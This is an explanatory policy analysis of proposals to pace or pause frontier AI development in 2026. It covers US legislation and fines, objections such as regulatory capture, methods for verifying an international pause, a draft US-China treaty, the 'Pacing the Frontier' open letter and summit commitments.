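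Nobody has settled what pacing means, Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, and that makes it easy to support in general terms. The detailed November plan was poorly received outside Anthropic, according to Terry in the *National Review*. Parekh notes that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, which may improve the plan's chances. But President Trump has said he doesn't want to put on the brakes, and he could veto a bill.

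Even if a rule passes, the penalty has to exceed what a company gains by breaking it, or it won't deter violations. Lifland and colleagues report that SB 27 would allow fines of $1 million per violation per day, or an unspecified percentage of worldwide annual revenue if that is more. Anthropic took in about $185 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so a $1 million fine would have little effect on it. A fine of 1% of its annual revenue would be about $680 million a day, which no company could ignore for long. The bill also wouldn't require independent checks of companies' figures until October 2028, 18 months after the cap took effect.

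### Objections

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company was shaping the rules to protect its own position. The charge has some merit, since a percentage cap would keep the company with the most chips ahead. A waiting period would instead narrow the lead, because it delays the leader's newest model while followers catch up. Capture is most likely where the rules are vague. Westover is particularly worried about safety cases, because auditors could favour one company over another for reasons unrelated to safety.

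Rules can also harm smaller firms, which have fewer lawyers and auditors. SB 27 would apply only to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research, so few start-ups would have to comply. But an exempt start-up could use the newest models for AI research without waiting, then sell the results to the company that made the models. A regulator could close this gap by treating research that a large developer buys as the developer's own.

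In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing national security concerns that it didn't define, according to CFR's *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*. Amodei's answer to the fear of such arbitrary decisions is a clear administrative process. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgements while the science of risk assessment is so weak, but would still rather give the government this power than trust companies to judge themselves. The order shows that officials can already interfere with AI companies on vague grounds, so a law with stated criteria might make their decisions less arbitrary. Fixed caps and waiting periods leave officials less discretion than a power to block.

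The hardest objection to answer is that a national law doesn't bind foreign rivals. Parrack's argument from the American advantage in computing power supports a rule lasting months, and perhaps longer if the advantage holds. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. That work could begin under a national rule, but the rule couldn't safely last that long unless China slowed down too.

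## Could rival countries agree to a pause and check it?

A pause lasting years would need an agreement between rival countries, above all the United States and China. Each government would have to know that the other had stopped. It would also want to be sure that the other couldn't get ahead by working in secret or by restarting faster when the pause ended.

In June 2026, Anthropic's essay on recursive self-improvement, *When AI builds itself*, said the company expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner". Well-resourced companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and agree on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who settles disputes. Anthropic did not specify any of these terms, and Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*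 called the proposal short on specifics.

The more a country thinks it could gain from being first, the better the checks must be. The prisoner's dilemma described earlier gives a rough idea of how good. A country gets 3 if both stop and 4 if it alone carries on, but only 1 if the rival catches it early and resumes work, because both are then racing again. If the chance of being caught is q, cheating is worth 4(1 − q) + q, or 4 − 3q, which is less than 3 once q is above one third. If a secret lead were worth 20 instead of 4, cheating would be worth 20 − 19q, and q would have to be above about 89%.

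### Ways to check

**Counting chips.** There is no international register of AI chips. But a few factories, mostly in Taiwan, make nearly all of them, so governments could track new chips from the factory onward. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think intelligence agencies probably already know where the large data centres are. Small clusters and chips already sold are much harder to find.

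Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and take about a week to do 10²² operations. At that rate, 1,600 of them would cost about $50 million and could do 10²⁴ operations in a week, a third of what DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continues for four years, 1,600 chips could do what takes 130,000 today.

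**Inspecting how chips are used.** Even if inspectors know where a data centre is, they have to find out whether it is training a new model or running an existing one. For now they would need continuing physical access, because devices that could report this remotely are at an early stage. Rodriguez and Cox's interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, lists equipment that engineers still have to build, including kits that would restrict existing chips to running finished models.

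Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from ordinary use, since a model spends much of that stage producing answers, just as it does for customers. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could also finish a small training run of 10²⁴ operations in under three hours, so monthly visits would be useless for catching such a run.

**Watching power demand.** Satellites can detect a data centre's heat, and electricity companies know how much power it uses. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would draw roughly 150 megawatts, as much as 100,000 American homes, which is hard to hide. A cluster of 1,600 would need only 2 or 3 megawatts, about as much as an ordinary factory. Power demand also shows only that the chips are running, not what they are used for, so a data centre could serve customers by day and train a model at night.

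It may work better as a limit than as a test. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China cap the gigawatts of new data centres. The cap would be crude, but inspectors could check it without looking at anyone's code.

**Reports from staff.** According to Scher and colleagues, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier research. Inspectors could interview them, and governments could protect and reward those who report violations. Staff can reveal things that counting chips would miss, such as a new training method. But a state can choose loyal staff and threaten them. Even American officials told Joseph Rotblat not to explain why he was leaving the Manhattan Project. A project that needs less computing probably needs fewer people, and as AI does more of the research, fewer people will know enough to report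 a violation.

Anthropic warns that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". The analyst Rob Enderle, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), says that scattered computers and research are much harder to track than nuclear facilities. For now, large runs are harder to hide than small ones because a developer can't easily conceal tens of thousands of chips, so the checks would work best if countries adopted them soon.

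### An agreement to stop for decades

Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted a full agreement. It would prevent superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe, which might take decades. These are the main limits:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Training an existing model further with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
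| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approved methods, if American and Chinese inspectors at the site both agree |
| Training with less than 10²² operations | Allowed |
| Keeping chips equal to more than 16 H100s together | Allowed only at declared, monitored sites |
| Research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating easier | Banned |

The top limit is a hundredth of the threshold in the Californian and New York laws, and below what some developers were already using in 2025. People could keep using existing models, and the agreement would allow exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

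Countries would have 120 days to gather their chips at declared sites and list them. They would update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A council, at first only the United States and China, would oversee a technical body that runs the system. Either country could demand changes to a training run or block it.

The research ban is the most intrusive part, but the limits would soon fail without it. If methods kept improving threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without permission. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of seven on its own.

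The head of the technical body could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. So if some research continued despite the ban, either country could keep the limits too loose by withholding approval.

Members would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out. If a country tried to build superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues compare this to past interventions against countries that broke arms-control agreements. They don't say how members would do this to a nuclear power, and both founding members are nuclear powers.

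They acknowledge other drawbacks. The United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers over researchers. They also accept that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign, so they suggest starting with transparency measures and building up to the full agreement.

### Pausing first, then negotiating

The AI Futures Project sees the pause in American AI research that Lifland wants as only a first step. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Either the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues or the project's own *AI 2040: Plan A* would be acceptable. *Plan A* is a scenario, presented as a recommendation, in which the two governments delay superintelligence until 2040. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without such action.

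Plan A would slow research, make AI companies more open and spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Each country would regulate its own companies, and the other countries would check that it did. Plan A estimates that about 99% of the computing useful for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare, and that the checking equipment would add at most 1% to the cost of a new centre.

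Plan A also calls for countries to destroy the computing power they have added since the agreement if it collapses. American companies have far more computing power than Chinese ones, so China could reasonably fear that the United States would keep buying chips during the pause and then pull further ahead. To make the destruction possible, each side could hold a switch that disables the other's new data centres, or the two could build them in third countries. In one example, the United States builds in Mongolia and China builds in Canada, where either side could destroy the other's data centres without starting a world war.

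If talks fail and China seems determined to race regardless, Lifland proposes resuming development as slowly as possible without losing to China, while trying to slow China down. Lifland's pause would almost certainly have to end, or turn into a slowdown, before anybody signed a full treaty. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The START treaty on nuclear weapons took nine years of intermittent talks.

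A simpler first agreement might still be possible in that time, since the nuclear powers stopped testing in 1958 without a treaty. Kokotajlo suggests that the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match those rules, because slower American progress would also slow China. But China might see the offer as a trap if it were backed by a plan to hold China back.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

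In an open letter of 28 July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", AI company staff asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They argued that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026).

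*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the open letter's signature list, lists the first 1,134 signers, 267 of whom stayed anonymous. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz) reports that there were 1,224 by the next day. The signers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and included Amodei, Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist. Axios reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed with White House officials the need to slow development.

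People who want a pause and people who only want the ability to pause could both sign, which probably explains why so many did. The signers didn't say what danger would justify slowing down, how far to slow, or who would decide. They also left the next step to governments. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, doubted that important groups would engage until Washington or Beijing treated pacing as a priority or at least a possibility.

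### What the United States and China have agreed

The two presidents met in Washington in September 2026 and in Shenzhen in November. Only the September meeting produced written commitments on AI.

| Subject | Date | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks on AI's risks and benefits | September | Written list of outcomes |
| A channel for communicating about AI incidents | September | Written list of outcomes |
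| Keeping AI under human control | November | Remark by Xi in China's official account |
| "Minimum guardrails" for AI | November | Press reports of the meeting |
| Humans involved in all military decisions that use AI | November | Remark by Bessent on television |

Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the September commitments and reports that the next round of talks is set for November. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said the leaders had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese list uses "AI".

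After the Shenzhen meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks, but it didn't mention guardrails or military decisions. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported the agreement on guardrails and that the presidents discussed superintelligence without defining it. The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

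None of this limits training or lets anyone inspect a data centre. An incident channel could still help, because a government that hears about an accident from its rival is less likely to mistake it for an attack. It would also give officials some practice at sharing awkward information. But each side decides what to report, so the channel can't show that either has paused development.

The United States also tightened limits on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. Amodei wants to keep such controls. They protect the American lead, which gives the United States more time to negotiate. But China may well ask for chips in return for letting inspectors in.

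### Is agreement impossible?

Amodei's case against a pause has changed. In an earlier interview, he said stopping AI wasn't possible because America's adversaries would build it anyway and investors with trillions of dollars at stake opposed even slight restraint. By September 2026, he wanted democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard checking would be. In November, he still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks AI can be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely.

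This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's June essay, which said it would be good for the world to have the option of a pause. A pause could be infeasible now and become feasible once there is a way to check it. But if a pause is undesirable even then, it's unclear why Anthropic would join one.

The claim that adversaries would build AI anyway assumes that they would rather race than stop together. Xi's remarks give the United States a reason to ask whether China would stop, though they don't show that it would. The argument about investors has also weakened a little, since Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its delay. But that delay was only six weeks, and investors would probably fight a halt of several years much harder.

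Another objection is that nobody can know what a rival government intends. Inspectors can count chips, but they can't tell whether its leaders plan to leave the agreement next year. Each side also suspects the other. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares days before its June essay.

The Center for American Progress argues that an agreement needs mutual self-interest, not trust. Arms control has never depended on knowing a rival's intentions. The United States and Russia carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years of START, and international inspectors monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities. These systems can fail, as they did when North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built a bomb. Scher and colleagues accept that a single such failure could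 be disastrous with superintelligence.

Intentions matter most when a country could act on them before anybody could respond. A government that expelled inspectors from a declared site with 100,000 H100s could do 10²⁶ operations there in under two weeks at full speed, or in about a month at a more realistic speed. The inspectors would know immediately, but their governments would have very little time to act. The switches in Plan A are meant for this situation, though a country would have to trust its rival not to use them without cause.

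Countries could gain much more time by dismantling their AI chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues think a country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They propose keeping the chips so that people can go on using today's AI.
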